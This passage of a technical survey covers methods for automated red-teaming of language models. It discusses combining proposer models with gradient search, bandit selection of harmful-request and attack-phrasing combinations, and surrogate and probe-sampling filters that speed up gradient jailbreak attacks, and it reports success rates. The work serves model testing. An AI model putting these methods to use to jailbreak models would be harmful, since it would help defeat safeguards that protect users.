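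When they trained the proposer by reinforcement learning, it learned to attack a single request but not the whole training set. They attribute this failure to the huge number of possible tokens and the rarity of successes. Later systems such as GPT-Red succeeded with far more compute and more detailed feedback. Trained attackers still tend to repeat themselves (covered in a later section). When Wichers and colleagues drew 400 inputs instead of 200 from their reinforcement-learning baseline, the number of distinct successes rose only from 22 to 24.

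### Choosing an arrangement

Seeding is the easiest to try because it leaves the gradient search unchanged. Injection makes more sense when the best score stays flat for many steps or the search keeps producing unreadable text. Training a proposer is worthwhile mainly for a tester with many requests or many similar target models.

| Arrangement | Access needed | What it preserves | How it fails |
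|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals as starting points | The target model's weights, or only its replies if rewriting replaces gradient search | Differences between the starting texts, as long as the runs stay separate | Similar starts lead every run to the same result |
| Both kinds of change in one pool (ADAPT) | Weights and next-token probabilities | The best texts of each group | Without separate groups, variations of one text take over the pool |
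| Proposals injected during the run (EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting) | Weights, and a score for each token if the program fixes the strongest ones | Wording or tokens that the gradient search found | The proposer makes the text more readable but weaker |
| Proposer trained with gradients | Weights of the target model, and a classifier with a gradient | What the proposer has learned, but no individual text | The proposer learns to exploit the classifier's mistakes |
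| Proposer trained on search results (AdvPrompter) | The target model's output probabilities | Successful texts, as training examples for later requests | A resistant target model gives it too few successes to learn from |

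## Deciding how much local search to run and what to keep from it

A proposer can write hundreds of inputs in the time that a full gradient search takes to improve one. The tester therefore has to ration gradient search, which plays the part of local search here, and decide what to do with the text it produces. Jakob lists the design questions that come with any memetic algorithm. Four remain after the tester has settled on gradient search as the method:

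- Which proposals get gradient search?
- How often does the program run it?
- How many steps does each run take?
- Does the improved text replace the proposal in the pool?

Jakob reports large savings from local search, but also cases in which a poor choice of method made the whole algorithm fail. The last question has the most developed theory, and its answer affects the other three.

### Two rules for the improved text

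Under the Lamarckian rule, the improved text replaces the original, so the next round of changes starts from the improved version. Under the Baldwinian rule, the original stays in the pool but gets the improved version's score.

The names come from biology. Lamarck thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Baldwin argued in 1896 that learning can steer evolution even if what is learned isn't inherited, because animals that can learn something useful are more likely to survive. Hinton and Nowlan simulated this in 1987 (summarised in *Neuroevolution Arena*, 2026). Only one combination of genes was any good, and random search had almost no chance of finding it. Populations that could learn found it far sooner than those that couldn't, because learning gave an advantage to individuals whose genes were close to that combination.

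### One deceptive block

*A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) compares the rules on a problem designed to mislead a search. A candidate is a string of *n* bits, divided into blocks of *k* bits. The score rises with each consecutive block of all ones, starting from the left. But in the first block that isn't all ones, the score is higher when the block has fewer ones, which leads the search away from the solution.

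On a single block of four bits, local search flips one bit at a time, always choosing the flip that gains the most, and stops when no flip helps.

| Block | Its own score | Where local search ends | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 3 | 0000 | 3 |
| 0001 | 2 | 0000 | 3 |
| 0011 | 1 | 0000 | 3 |
| 0111 | 0 | 1111 | 4 |
| 1111 | 4 | 1111 | 4 |

Suppose the search is stuck at 0000. It makes new strings by flipping each bit with a small probability and accepts a new string if it scores at least as well as the current one.

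Every string between 0000 and 1111 scores worse than 0000, so without local search all four bits have to flip at once to reach 1111. With the Lamarckian rule, three flips are enough because local search makes the fourth. Two flips make no progress because local search turns 0011 back into 0000, which the program then stores.

With the Baldwinian rule, 0011 scores 3, the same as 0000, so the search can accept it and keep its two ones. One more flip gives 0111, which scores 4. The search can move among strings with the same score until it is one flip away from a higher-scoring one.

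Benito and colleagues proved how the number of iterations grows with *n* for a search that keeps one string at a time. The table also shows the count when each step of local search takes *n* evaluations, one for each bit it could flip. The figures in brackets are for *n* = 100 and *k* = 4 and omit constant factors.

| Rule | Iterations | Evaluations, with local search charged |
|---|---|---|
| No local search | *n*<sup>*k*+1</sup> (10 billion) | *n*<sup>*k*+1</sup> (10 billion) |
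| Lamarckian | *n*<sup>*k*</sup> (100 million) | *n*<sup>*k*+1</sup> (10 billion) |
| Baldwinian | *n*<sup>2</sup> (10,000) | *n*<sup>4</sup> (100 million) |

Counting local search's evaluations removes the whole Lamarckian advantage and much of the Baldwinian one. A Lamarckian search starts each iteration from a string that local search has already finished, so a new string needs only a few repairs. A Baldwinian search never stores its repairs, so many of the blocks that count as complete are one bit short in the stored string. Local search has to complete them again every time the string is evaluated, which takes on the order of *n* steps of *n* evaluations each.

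When each local-search step counts as *n* evaluations, the Baldwinian rule is the slowest of the three for blocks of two bits, ties for blocks of three and is the fastest for blocks of four or more. The paper puts the threshold above four, but its bounds favour the Baldwinian rule at four as well. A more efficient local search could use fewer than *n* evaluations per step, but the Lamarckian search would still need at least *n*<sup>*k*</sup> evaluations, so it would be slower than the Baldwinian rule for blocks of five bits or more.

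In text, the equivalent of a long block would be a rewording that brings no improvement until several words have changed.

### The rules on graph problems

Benito and colleagues also ran the rules on two standard problems about graphs, which are networks of linked points. The first is to find the largest independent set, a set of points with no two linked. The second is to find a maximum cut, which divides the points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. They used 7,500 test graphs of each of six kinds, with three runs per graph and 40,000 evaluations per run. The table gives average results for large Erdős–Rényi graphs, whose points are linked at random.

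| Method | Size of independent set | Links cut |
|---|---|---|
| No local search | 30.7 | 23,549 |
| Lamarckian | 37.8 | 23,862 |
| Baldwinian | 42.1 | 23,857 |
| Specialised solver | 45.6 | 23,884 |

The Baldwinian rule did clearly better on independent sets, and the two rules did almost equally well on maximum cut. A mixed rule, which stored the improved version with some fixed probability, had no consistent advantage. Its best setting was closer to whichever pure rule did better on the problem.

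The comparison favours the Baldwinian rule in one respect, because the budget of 40,000 evaluations did not include local search steps. On another set of large graphs, an independent-set run took 19.7 seconds with the Baldwinian rule, 3.4 seconds with the Lamarckian rule and 2.5 seconds without local search. In the same time, the Lamarckian search could have evaluated almost six times as many candidates as the Baldwinian search.

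Local search also improved a valid solution for maximum cut, but for independent sets it only removed points until no two were connected. Storing the result therefore discarded points that a later change might have made usable, which probably explains part of why the Lamarckian rule did worse. Gradient search can do similar damage when it overwrites a proposal's own words, but not when it changes only a few tokens added after them.

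The Baldwinian populations also stayed more varied than the Lamarckian ones throughout the runs. On the large Erdős–Rényi graphs, they found an average of 95 different best independent sets per run, compared with 24 for the Lamarckian populations. But more variety didn't always lead to more solutions. On maximum cut, the Lamarckian search usually found more distinct best solutions, even though its population became very uniform. The version without local search kept a more varied population than the Lamarckian one and still did worse.

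### Crediting a proposal with what gradient search reached

Under the Baldwinian rule, a combined search keeps the readable proposal in the pool and credits it with the score that gradient search reached from it. Suppose the proposer writes two requests for the limerick test. Ten gradient steps lower the loss of request A from 2.0 to 1.6 and the loss of request B from 2.6 to 0.9. A search that scores proposals as written ranks A first, while one that uses the credited score ranks B first. The proposer then writes new versions of B from its original text.

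The program should also store the optimised string, in a separate archive, because that is the input that may make the target model fail. The judge needs to evaluate the reply to that string. B can receive good credit without causing a failure on its own.

Under the Baldwinian rule, the proposer never rewrites the optimised string, so it can't weaken the string as GPT-4o-mini did. Benito and colleagues describe a related advantage in evolutionary robotics, where the candidate is a plan for building a robot. It may be impossible to write what the finished robot learns back into the plan, and the rule doesn't require this.

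No one appears to have published a comparison of the two rules in red-teaming. EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting used only the Lamarckian rule, so their results don't show which is better.

*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (Gallego, 2026) reports the closest test with a language model. The model wrote programs with the numbers left blank, a numerical optimiser filled them in, and the search ranked each program by its score after tuning. *LLM-SR* (2024) had already divided the work this way to find equations. In one of Gallego's tasks, a team of simulated players had to balance picking apples against cleaning a river. One strategy scored worst of all the proposals with the language model's own numbers (−0.10) but best after tuning (0.58). A search that ranked untuned programs discarded this strategy and never scored above 0.48.

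Gallego also states when this kind of mistake happens. Let *F* be a proposal's score after tuning and Δ the amount that tuning adds. The untuned ranking prefers a worse proposal *b* to a better proposal *a* whenever

$$\Delta(a)-\Delta(b)>F(a)-F(b).$$

If gradient search improves all proposals by about the same amount, the tester can rank them as written. Crediting each proposal with its score after the search is worth the extra computation when the improvements differ a lot. The tester can check this by running gradient search on 20 or so proposals and comparing their rankings before and after.

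This experiment supports only the crediting half of the Baldwinian rule, because Gallego's search kept the tuned numbers and showed them to the language model, which is Lamarckian. The running times also differ from those in red-teaming. His language model took minutes per proposal and an evaluation took seconds or less, so 100 evaluations per proposal added between 10% and 100% to the total running time. In red-teaming, a call to the proposer takes seconds and ten gradient steps can take a minute.

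A purely Lamarckian step can also improve results enough to justify the extra calls it uses. *T-GADE* (Ogawa and Mori, 2026) used a language model to evolve rules for packing items into bins. After each evaluation, another call to a language model tried to repair the rule, and a successful repair could replace the original. The repair calls counted towards the same budget of 400 calls. The version with repairs won 9 of 10 paired runs, with median waste of 0.8%, compared with 3.9% without them. Ogawa and Mori didn't test a Baldwinian version.

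Credited scores are comparable only between proposals that received the same number of gradient steps. They also vary by chance, because repeated gradient searches from the same text can reach very different scores. The program should therefore repeat the search on a top-ranked proposal before generating many new versions from it.

Too much gradient search can make the credits useless. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) notes Turney's finding that learning can slow evolution down as well as speed it up. In red-teaming, this could happen if 500 steps bring the loss close to zero from almost any proposal. The proposals would then have nearly the same credit, leaving little basis for selecting among them. Crediting each proposal after 10 or 20 steps preserves the differences.

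As with the repeated repairs in the bit-string problem, each rewritten proposal needs a new gradient search, because the pool holds only unimproved text. If gradient search changes only tokens appended to the proposal, the program can start the new search from the tokens that worked for the parent. Starting from earlier successes helped a great deal in tests by Xu and colleagues, but it has not been tested between a parent and its rewritten child.

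### How often and how long

*Parametrization and Balancing Local and Global Search* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews two settings that control the amount of local search. Frequency is how often the algorithm runs it, and depth is the maximum number of steps per run. The two settings depend on each other. Ishibuchi and colleagues varied the probability of local search and the number of neighbouring solutions examined per step in a scheduling problem, and got the best results when the product of the two was between 1 and 10. A tester who increases one should therefore expect to reduce the other.

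Hart's experiments from 1994 suggest that algorithms with large populations do best when they use local search rarely. Local search also lets an algorithm work with a smaller population. Jakob recommends a population an eighth to a tenth of the size that works without local search, so a pool of 200 proposals could shrink to 20 or 25.

Land raised two objections to generally running local search on the highest-scoring candidates. It strengthens candidates that already dominate the population, and good candidates are often close to a local optimum, where further improvements are small and hard to find. Land suggested choosing candidates that are as far apart as possible. Hart made local search less likely for any candidate with duplicates in the population. In the limerick test, a tester could group the proposals by topic and run gradient search on the best one in each group.

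Sudholt's theorems show that no default depth for local search is safe. In one constructed problem, a path climbs to a local optimum, and the solutions lie beside it, partway up. If local search stops too early, the result is still worse than the rest of the population, and selection discards it. If it runs too long, it passes the solutions and ends at the local optimum. The algorithm is efficient at the right depth, but if the depth is off by log<sup>3</sup> *n* steps or more, where *n* is the number of bits, the running time grows faster than any polynomial.

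How often local search runs can matter just as much. In another pair of problems, local search advances along one path and random mutation along another, and the outcome depends on which path the algorithm completes first. Halving the frequency of local search makes an efficient search take exponential time on one problem and has the opposite effect on the other.

Sudholt designed these problems to be as sensitive as possible, and real ones are probably milder. Gradient search on an opening can still run too long, because a lower loss sometimes brings more incomplete or off-topic replies. To guard against this, the program can save the current input every 50 steps and have the judge examine a reply to each saved input. For a run of 500 steps with 200-token replies, this adds about 2,000 forward passes to the 256,000 the run already takes.

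### Short trials on a fixed budget

Instead of guessing which proposals deserve a long run, the program can give each one a short trial. Land called this a local search "sniff": run a few steps, record the gain and the effort, and use the gain per unit of effort to predict how well further steps would do. A budget of 256,000 forward passes allows several plans, with 512 candidates per step:

| Plan | Trials | Longer runs | Total forward passes |
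|---|---|---|---|
| One run | None | 500 steps on one proposal | 256,000 |
| Trials, then one run | 10 steps on each of 20 proposals (102,400) | 300 steps on the best (153,600) | 256,000 |
| Two rounds of trials | 10 steps on each of 20 (102,400), then 20 more on the best 5 (51,200) | 200 steps on the best (102,400) | 256,000 |

Suppose one plan runs 500 search steps on a single random proposal. Another uses the same total by running 10 trial steps on each of 20 independent proposals, then 300 more on the most promising. Suppose also that one proposal in ten is promising, and that only promising proposals can lead to a failure, which they do in 60% of 500-step runs and 50% of 310-step runs. The first plan then finds a failure 6% of the time. The second has an 88% chance of including at least one promising proposal, so it finds a failure 44% of the time if the trials always identify a promising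 proposal when there is one.

The trials don't have to be very accurate for the second plan to match the first. It only needs to pick a promising proposal 12% of the time, slightly more often than the 10% from picking at random. But if the 20 proposals are near-copies that are all promising or all hopeless, the trials can't help find a better one, and the success rate drops to 5%.

Sudholt mentions two drawbacks of Land's method. Reliable trials can use a lot of computation, and early progress may not predict later progress. The second is a concern for gradient search because, if the added tokens start as exclamation marks, the first few steps may lower the loss quickly for any proposal.

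Ranking proposals by gain can also give a different order from ranking them by level. Suppose one falls from 3.0 to 2.2 in ten steps and another from 1.5 to 1.3. Land's measure ranks the first higher. At these rates it would overtake the second after another 15 steps, but improvements usually get rarer. The second round of trials in the table can keep both proposals for longer.

A tester can use logs from ordinary runs to check whether the trials are long enough. If the ranking of 20 runs at step 10 correlates only weakly with their ranking at step 300, 10-step trials are too short.

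### Choosing operators by past results

So far the tester has fixed the mix of rewriting, combining and gradient search in advance, but the program can also adjust it during the run according to what has worked. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Automated Operator Portfolio for Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) divides this adjustment into credit assignment, which sets how much reward an operator gets for its results, and operator selection, which uses the rewards to choose the next operator.

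The simplest selection rule, probability matching, uses each operator in proportion to its reward. Adaptive pursuit shifts most of the effort to the best operator and leaves the others a small minimum share. A third approach treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for each pull. One common bandit rule, the upper confidence bound, chooses the operator with the highest value of

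$$\hat r_i+C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_i}},$$

where *r̂<sub>i</sub>* is the operator's average reward, *n<sub>i</sub>* the number of times the program has used it, *N* the total for all operators and *C* a constant. The second term is large for operators with few trials.

Suppose the program divides its budget into equal slots and gives a slot a reward of 1 if it improves on the best score so far.

| Operator | Slots used | Improvements | Average reward | Value at *C* = 1 | Value at *C* = 0.1 |
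|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 12 | 6 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.57 |
| Rewriting | 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| Combining | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 0.17 |

With *C* = 1, the program tries combining next, because two slots are too few to rule it out. With *C* = 0.1, it continues with gradient search. Probability matching would give 60% of the slots to gradient search, 40% to rewriting and none to combining. The slots have to use the same amount of compute because one gradient step takes 512 forward passes, while a rewrite takes one call to the proposer and a few evaluations.

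An operator's value can change during a run. Rewriting may help most at the start, and gradient search may help most once the pool contains good proposals. *Rethinking Selection in Generational Genetic Algorithms to Solve Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2024) describes the first bandit method for choosing operators, from 2008, which used a statistical test to detect such changes and restarted its estimates when it found one. *Adaptive Operator Selection Based on Dynamic Thompson Sampling for MOEA/D* (Sun and Li, 2020) adapts another bandit rule, Thompson sampling, to changing rewards. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each operator's reward, draws a random value from each, and uses the operator with the highest draw.

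The size of an improvement is a poor reward when the typical size changes during a search. The loss may fall by 0.5 in one early step and by 0.01 in a later one. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012) bases the reward on how an operator's results rank among those of all operators, which makes it less sensitive to the scale of the score.

Credit is harder to assign to operators in a combined search because a rewrite often lowers a proposal's score at first, and the improvement appears only after gradient search. A program that rewards the last operator to change the text would credit gradient search for nearly everything and gradually stop using the proposer. Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2009), in *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, credited operators for solutions with links to later generations. A simpler remedy is to use the Baldwinian score, rewarding a rewrite for the result that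 a short gradient search reaches from it.

Brandenberger and colleagues treat the whole problem as one of spending a budget. In their framework of generation, mutation and recombination, every operator has a cost, and a policy chooses the next operator and its inputs from the results so far. The best that any policy can achieve with a budget *B* is

$$V_B^*=\sup_{\mathrm{cost}(\pi)\le B}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_t U(z_t)\Big],$$

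where *π* is the policy, *z<sub>t</sub>* are the candidates it produces and *U* is the score. Gradient search fits into this framework as an expensive kind of mutation.

The proof that a search can need all three operators uses points on a plane. Generation occasionally supplies a necessary starting point, recombination finds the midpoint of two points, and mutation moves a point upwards. The target is at a particular position and height, so no operator can replace the others. Recombination produces no gain in this example until generation has supplied the starting point, so a selection rule shouldn't reduce any operator's share to zero because of poor early results.

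They also proved that a search may need to keep many candidates. In a puzzle about finding *n* hidden bits, each candidate gives a clue, and the search can combine clues. If the pool can hold *w* candidates, the search needs on the order of *w* + 2<sup>*n*−*w*</sup> queries. For 20 bits, that is about 20 queries with a pool of 20 candidates and about 1,000 with a pool of 10. The framework doesn't specify how to assign credit.

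### A bandit in red-teaming

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, used a bandit to choose the proposer's instructions. Each instruction combines one of about 50,000 harmful requests with one of about 13,000 ways of phrasing an attack, both from a public collection. An earlier system, WildTeaming, combined them at random. The adaptive version works as follows:

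1. The program draws 500 random combinations.
2. A small neural network with 2,201 weights estimates the reward of each one and how uncertain the estimate is.
3. The program draws a random value from each estimate and selects the combination with the highest draw, as in Thompson sampling.
4. The proposer writes an attack from that instruction, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is unsafe.
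5. The network trains on the verdict. If the attack succeeded, the program never uses that exact combination again.

The network receives numerical summaries of the texts' meaning, so each result also updates its estimates for similar instructions. Without this, 10,000 trials would give almost no information about hundreds of millions of combinations.

Zymet and colleagues ran a cautious version, which explores widely, and an aggressive one, which concentrates on what has worked. The table shows the results of 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B. Similarity is the average across pairs of successful attacks, and a higher number means the attacks are more alike.

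| | Random | Cautious bandit | Aggressive bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Similarity | 0.262 | 0.265 | 0.352 |

The aggressive bandit had almost three times as many successes as the cautious one but covered fewer requests. It used each successful request about four times on average. A tester who wants to know how many kinds of request cause failures would learn more from the cautious version, despite its lower success rate. The constant *C* in the upper confidence bound controls the same trade-off.

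Some of what the bandit learned transferred to another model. After training against Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded in 25.4% of trials against the much larger Llama-3-70B without further training, still almost three times the random rate. A tester could therefore do some of the training on a smaller model.

The judge Llama Guard 2 supplied both the rewards and the success rates in the table, so the bandits may have learned to favour replies that it wrongly flags. With a different judge, the success rate against Llama-3-70B on HarmBench requests was 93.4%. However, the program could try each request up to 150 times and stopped at the first flag, so the chance of counting a wrongly flagged reply as a success grew with each try.

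The system chooses what to request from the proposer, and it has no gradient search. Its results show that a bandit can learn from a judge's verdicts during a red-teaming run, but they don't show that a bandit can divide a budget between a proposer and gradient search.

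## Using a cheaper model to filter candidates

Each step of gradient search runs the target model on 512 candidates and discards all but one. A surrogate, a model that predicts the score with less compute, can remove many of them before the target model runs on them. In red-teaming, the surrogate may be a smaller language model, a formula applied to the target model's internal activity, or an open model used in place of a closed one. The predicted gradients of Ciosek and colleagues, by contrast, save only the backward pass. The tester has to decide how much of the search to base on the surrogate's predictions.

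### Three schedules

Evolutionary algorithms combine a surrogate with true evaluations in three main ways.

| Schedule | What the surrogate decides | What gets a true evaluation | Effect of a wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter offspring before evaluation | Whether a new candidate is worth evaluating | Every new candidate that enters the pool | The search loses a good candidate |
| Evaluate part of each generation | Which candidates to evaluate, and how the rest rank | The most promising share, such as half | A poor candidate can stay in the pool on its predicted score |
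| Run whole generations on the surrogate | All selection for a set number of generations | The best candidate at the end | Later generations build on the mistake |

In the limerick test, suppose the pool holds 40 requests and a small model estimates how likely each is to produce the opening. With the first schedule, the target model processes only rewrites that the small model scores above their parents. With the second, it processes the 20 requests with the highest estimates, and the others keep the small model's estimate. With the third, the proposer and the small model run for 30 rounds without the target model, which then processes one request.

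*AutoRed* (2025) uses a variant of the first schedule. A verifier scores the proposer's inputs, and the program keeps the high-scoring ones and sends the low-scoring ones back for rewriting. Rewriting can improve weak proposals, but it also pushes the proposer towards inputs that the verifier overrates.

Writing in 2013, Bhattacharya found no concrete basis for choosing one schedule over another. A recent experiment provides one, at least for numerical problems.

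### How accurate the surrogate has to be

Real surrogates differ in more than accuracy, which makes the schedules hard to compare. Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025) therefore built an artificial surrogate in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*. It compares two candidates by their true scores, then reverses the answer with a fixed probability. An accuracy of 0.5 means it guesses at random, and 1.0 means it is always correct.

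The experiments covered accuracies from 0.5 to 1.0 with each schedule, on six standard test functions with 10 and 30 variables. Every run had a population of 40 and a limit of 2,000 true evaluations, not counting those inside the artificial surrogate. Each setting was repeated 21 times.

With the same budget, the search can run for many more generations if the program evaluates fewer candidates. With 30 variables, the first 150 evaluations go to the starting sample. The remaining 1,850 are enough for 46 generations without a surrogate, 92 if the program evaluates half of each generation, and 55,500 if it evaluates one candidate every 30 generations.

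| Schedule | Result at accuracy 0.5 | Effect of higher accuracy | Recommended when accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter offspring | About the same as no surrogate | Improves results all the way to 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evaluate part of each generation | The same as no surrogate, or better | Little further gain above about 0.7 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Run whole generations | Worse than no surrogate on most functions | Little further gain above about 0.8 | 0.57 to 0.99 |

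A coin flip does no harm as a filter because it rejects half the candidates at random without using any evaluations on them. The true evaluation then screens out any poor candidates that get through. But the filter also rejects good candidates, which is probably why it did worse than partial evaluation at low accuracy.

Running whole generations with random selection is worse because nothing corrects the errors for 30 generations. Each generation keeps 40 of 80 parents and offspring, so the best candidate has about a 50% chance of surviving each one and about a one-in-a-billion chance of surviving all 30. The program then uses its one true evaluation on a candidate that has drifted at random. If selection is even slightly better than chance, the result reverses, because small gains can add up over tens of thousands of generations.

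The thresholds are approximate. Hanawa and colleagues found them by testing accuracies 0.01 apart, and the accuracy at which whole generations became the better choice ranged from 0.51 to 0.57, depending on the function. The recommendation to filter at an accuracy of 1.0 is based on three of the six functions, and no real surrogate is that accurate.

The experiment's main limitation is that the artificial surrogate's errors were random and evenly distributed. It erred independently on each comparison, so a candidate that won by mistake would probably lose the next time. If a surrogate like this has an accuracy of 0.6 and compares the same two candidates 101 times, the majority answer will be right about 98% of the time. A language model's errors are systematic. It gives the same two inputs the same scores every time, and it may overrate every input of a certain kind, such as those with a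 polite opening. Repeating the comparison doesn't correct these errors, and the search collects the inputs that the model overrates. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that a real surrogate's accuracy varies from region to region and changes during a run. For a language model, an accuracy of 0.57 is therefore unlikely to be enough to run whole generations safely, though no direct test on language models supports a particular figure.

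The experiment also ignored the cost of generating candidates. Thirty generations of 40 offspring require 1,200 proposals for each true evaluation. At 0.7 cents per call, the price in the study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, those proposals would cost $8.40, far more than most evaluations. Long runs on a surrogate make more sense for gradient search, which generates candidates at almost no cost.

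### Errors that help

In the second and third schedules, Hanawa and colleagues got better results on several functions with an accuracy of 0.8 or 0.9 than with perfect accuracy. This is probably because occasional mistakes let weaker candidates survive, which kept the population varied.

*Curse and Blessing of Uncertainty in Evolutionary Algorithm Using Approximation* (Ong, Zhou and Lim, 2006) names two effects of surrogate error. The "curse" is that errors can stop a search or lead it to a false optimum, and the "blessing" is that they can also lead it to a better solution than the true score would. *Evolutionary Optimization for Computationally Expensive Problems* (Lim, 2009) illustrates both with a bumpy curve. A flexible surrogate that passes through every known point can dip between them where the true curve has no minimum, and the search ends up in that dip. A simple parabola fits the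 points less closely but smooths out the bumps, so the search passes over small dips that would have trapped it on the true curve.

The best surrogate depends on the problem. Lim gave each method 8,000 true evaluations on functions with 30 variables, where lower values are better. On the Ackley function, which has many small dips, the average result was 12.4 without a surrogate, 6.4 with a Gaussian process (a flexible surrogate) and 1.4 with a low-order polynomial. On the Rosenbrock function, a long curved valley, the result was 410 without a surrogate, 30 with the Gaussian process and 67 with the polynomial. Since a tester rarely knows the function's shape in advance, Lim ran local search on two surrogates at once, one accurate and one smooth, and kept whichever result had the better true score. This matched or beat the alternatives in 43 of 50 comparisons.

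To separate the harm a surrogate's errors do from the benefit they bring, Lim also ran a control with an error-free surrogate. It used the true score wherever the others used a prediction, but didn't count those evaluations toward the budget. A real surrogate that beats this control must be benefiting from its errors. The same control would work in red-teaming. The program would filter candidates using the target model's own loss and count only the evaluations that would remain with a real filter.

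Learned surrogates also make systematic errors, and using one can increase the number of simulated steps needed as well as reduce it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, evolved controllers for simulated robots. Their surrogate was a reward-predicting network already produced during training, so it needed no extra training. When it replaced the simulator in 60% of generations, a walking robot reached a set score after 0.77 million simulated steps instead of 3.57 million. On a swimming task, however, the same change increased the steps a second algorithm needed from 0.74 million to 1.49 million.

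Their program always kept the controller with the best true evaluation in the population, whatever its predicted score. Without this rule, results on the two tasks they checked improved early and then dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's predictions were roughly accurate for the population as a whole but biased for its best members.

### Probe sampling

Probe sampling applies the first schedule to gradient search. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* introduced it in 2024, so its target models are now old, but it remains a clear worked example. The surrogate, or draft model, was usually GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the main target model was Llama-2-7B. Each step works as follows:

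1. Gradient search draws its usual batch of 512 candidates.
2. The draft model computes the loss of all 512. At the same time, the target model computes the loss of 32 of them, drawn at random. These 32 are the probe set.
3. The program ranks the probe set by each model's losses and computes *α*, the agreement between the two rankings.
4. It keeps the (1 − *α*) × 512/*R* candidates with the lowest draft losses, where *R* is a setting. It always keeps at least one.
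5. The target model computes the exact loss of the candidates that remain.
6. The best candidate from the probe set and the filtered set becomes the current input.

With *R* = 8, the value that the researchers chose, the filter works out like this:

| Agreement *α* | Candidates that pass the filter | Target-model runs, with the probe set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 64 |
| 0 | 64 | 96 |

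When the two models agree closely, the program relies on the draft model and keeps few candidates. When they don't agree at all, the filter effectively chooses at random, so the step is equivalent to an ordinary one with a batch of about 96.

Anyone implementing this should check which formula the program uses for *α*. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which Wang and colleagues give as

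$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)},$$

where *k* is the number of candidates and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the difference between candidate *i*'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The probe-sampling paper prints the formula with a 3 in place of the 6. For unrelated rankings, the sum of the squared differences averages *k*(*k*² − 1)/6, so the printed formula gives 0.5, not 0. A program that followed it would keep 32 candidates when the draft model was useless, instead of 64.

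The paper's code calls a standard Spearman function, which gives 0 for unrelated rankings. The reported results also fit the code better, because under the printed formula GPT-2's average agreement of 0.45 would mean it ranked candidates slightly worse than chance.

On 100 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B, probe sampling cut the time per step from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, and the attack success rate rose from 69% to 81%. The evidence that it saves time is strong. Calculations per step fell by a factor of five, and steps on Vicuna-7B took about half as long. With probe sampling, a genetic search called AutoDAN (not the gradient-based method of the same name) ran more than twice as fast with almost the same success rate.

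The evidence for the higher success rate is weaker. With 100 requests, a difference of 12 points is about two standard errors, and the judge only looked for refusal phrases. The researchers suggest that filtering adds useful randomness, but one of their tests casts doubt on this. On a separate set of 100 requests, they varied the size of the probe set. When it included all 512 candidates, the target model evaluated the whole batch and the program picked the best, just as ordinary gradient search does. The success rate should then have been close to ordinary gradient search's 66% on those requests, but it was 87%. Some of the gain must therefore come from something other than the filter, such as a difference between the two implementations. A comparison with a random filter of the same size would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

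The choice of draft model mattered. The table shows results on the same separate set of requests.

| Draft model | Parameters | Average agreement | Success rate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66% | 9.16 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.45 | 85% | 2.60 |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 0.51 | 81% | 2.82 |
| Flan-T5 | 248 million | 0.61 | 57% | 3.89 |
| BART | 406 million | 0.46 | 76% | 2.93 |
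| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 0.52 | 72% | 3.38 |
| Phi | 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 82% | 4.83 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 1.3 billion | 0.35 | 91% | 3.93 |

Filtering with Flan-T5 gave a lower success rate than the unfiltered search, even though Flan-T5 had the highest agreement with the target model. Sheared-LLaMA, a cut-down version of Llama 2, had the lowest agreement and the highest success rate. This may be partly because higher agreement makes the filter stricter. At their average agreements, Flan-T5 passed about 25 candidates per step and Sheared-LLaMA about 42. Filtering too strictly also did harm with GPT-2. The success rate was 60% at *R* = 64, which leaves about four candidates.

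Rank correlation can also miss the error that matters most. Suppose a draft model ranks 32 candidates exactly as the target model does, except that it puts the best one last. The correlation is still 0.82, but a filter based on this draft model would always discard the best candidate.

### A value read from the target model

The target model's own activations can also serve as a surrogate, since the model computes them anyway while it writes a reply. The linear formula that Jao and Lampinen use to guide long audits, a Value Probe, works this way. It predicts the value of a conversation *s*, which is

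$$V(s)=r(s)+0.9\,V(s'),$$

where *r*(*s*) is the judge's score for the latest turn and *s′* is the conversation one turn later. If the conversation branches, *V*(*s′*) is the average or the maximum over the branches. In a three-turn conversation with judge scores of 0, 0 and 1, the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The early turns get credit for leading to the unsafe reply, so the probe can learn to recognise a promising conversation before anything unsafe appears in it.

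During an audit, the program keeps four conversations going. At each of 12 turns, an auditor model writes two possible next messages for each conversation, the target model replies to all eight, and the probe picks which four conversations to continue. The judge scores the replies only after the audit, so this resembles the third schedule, with all selection based on the surrogate.

The table shows each audit's highest judge score, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged across 18 behaviours with ten audits each. The standard audit used the same number of tokens.

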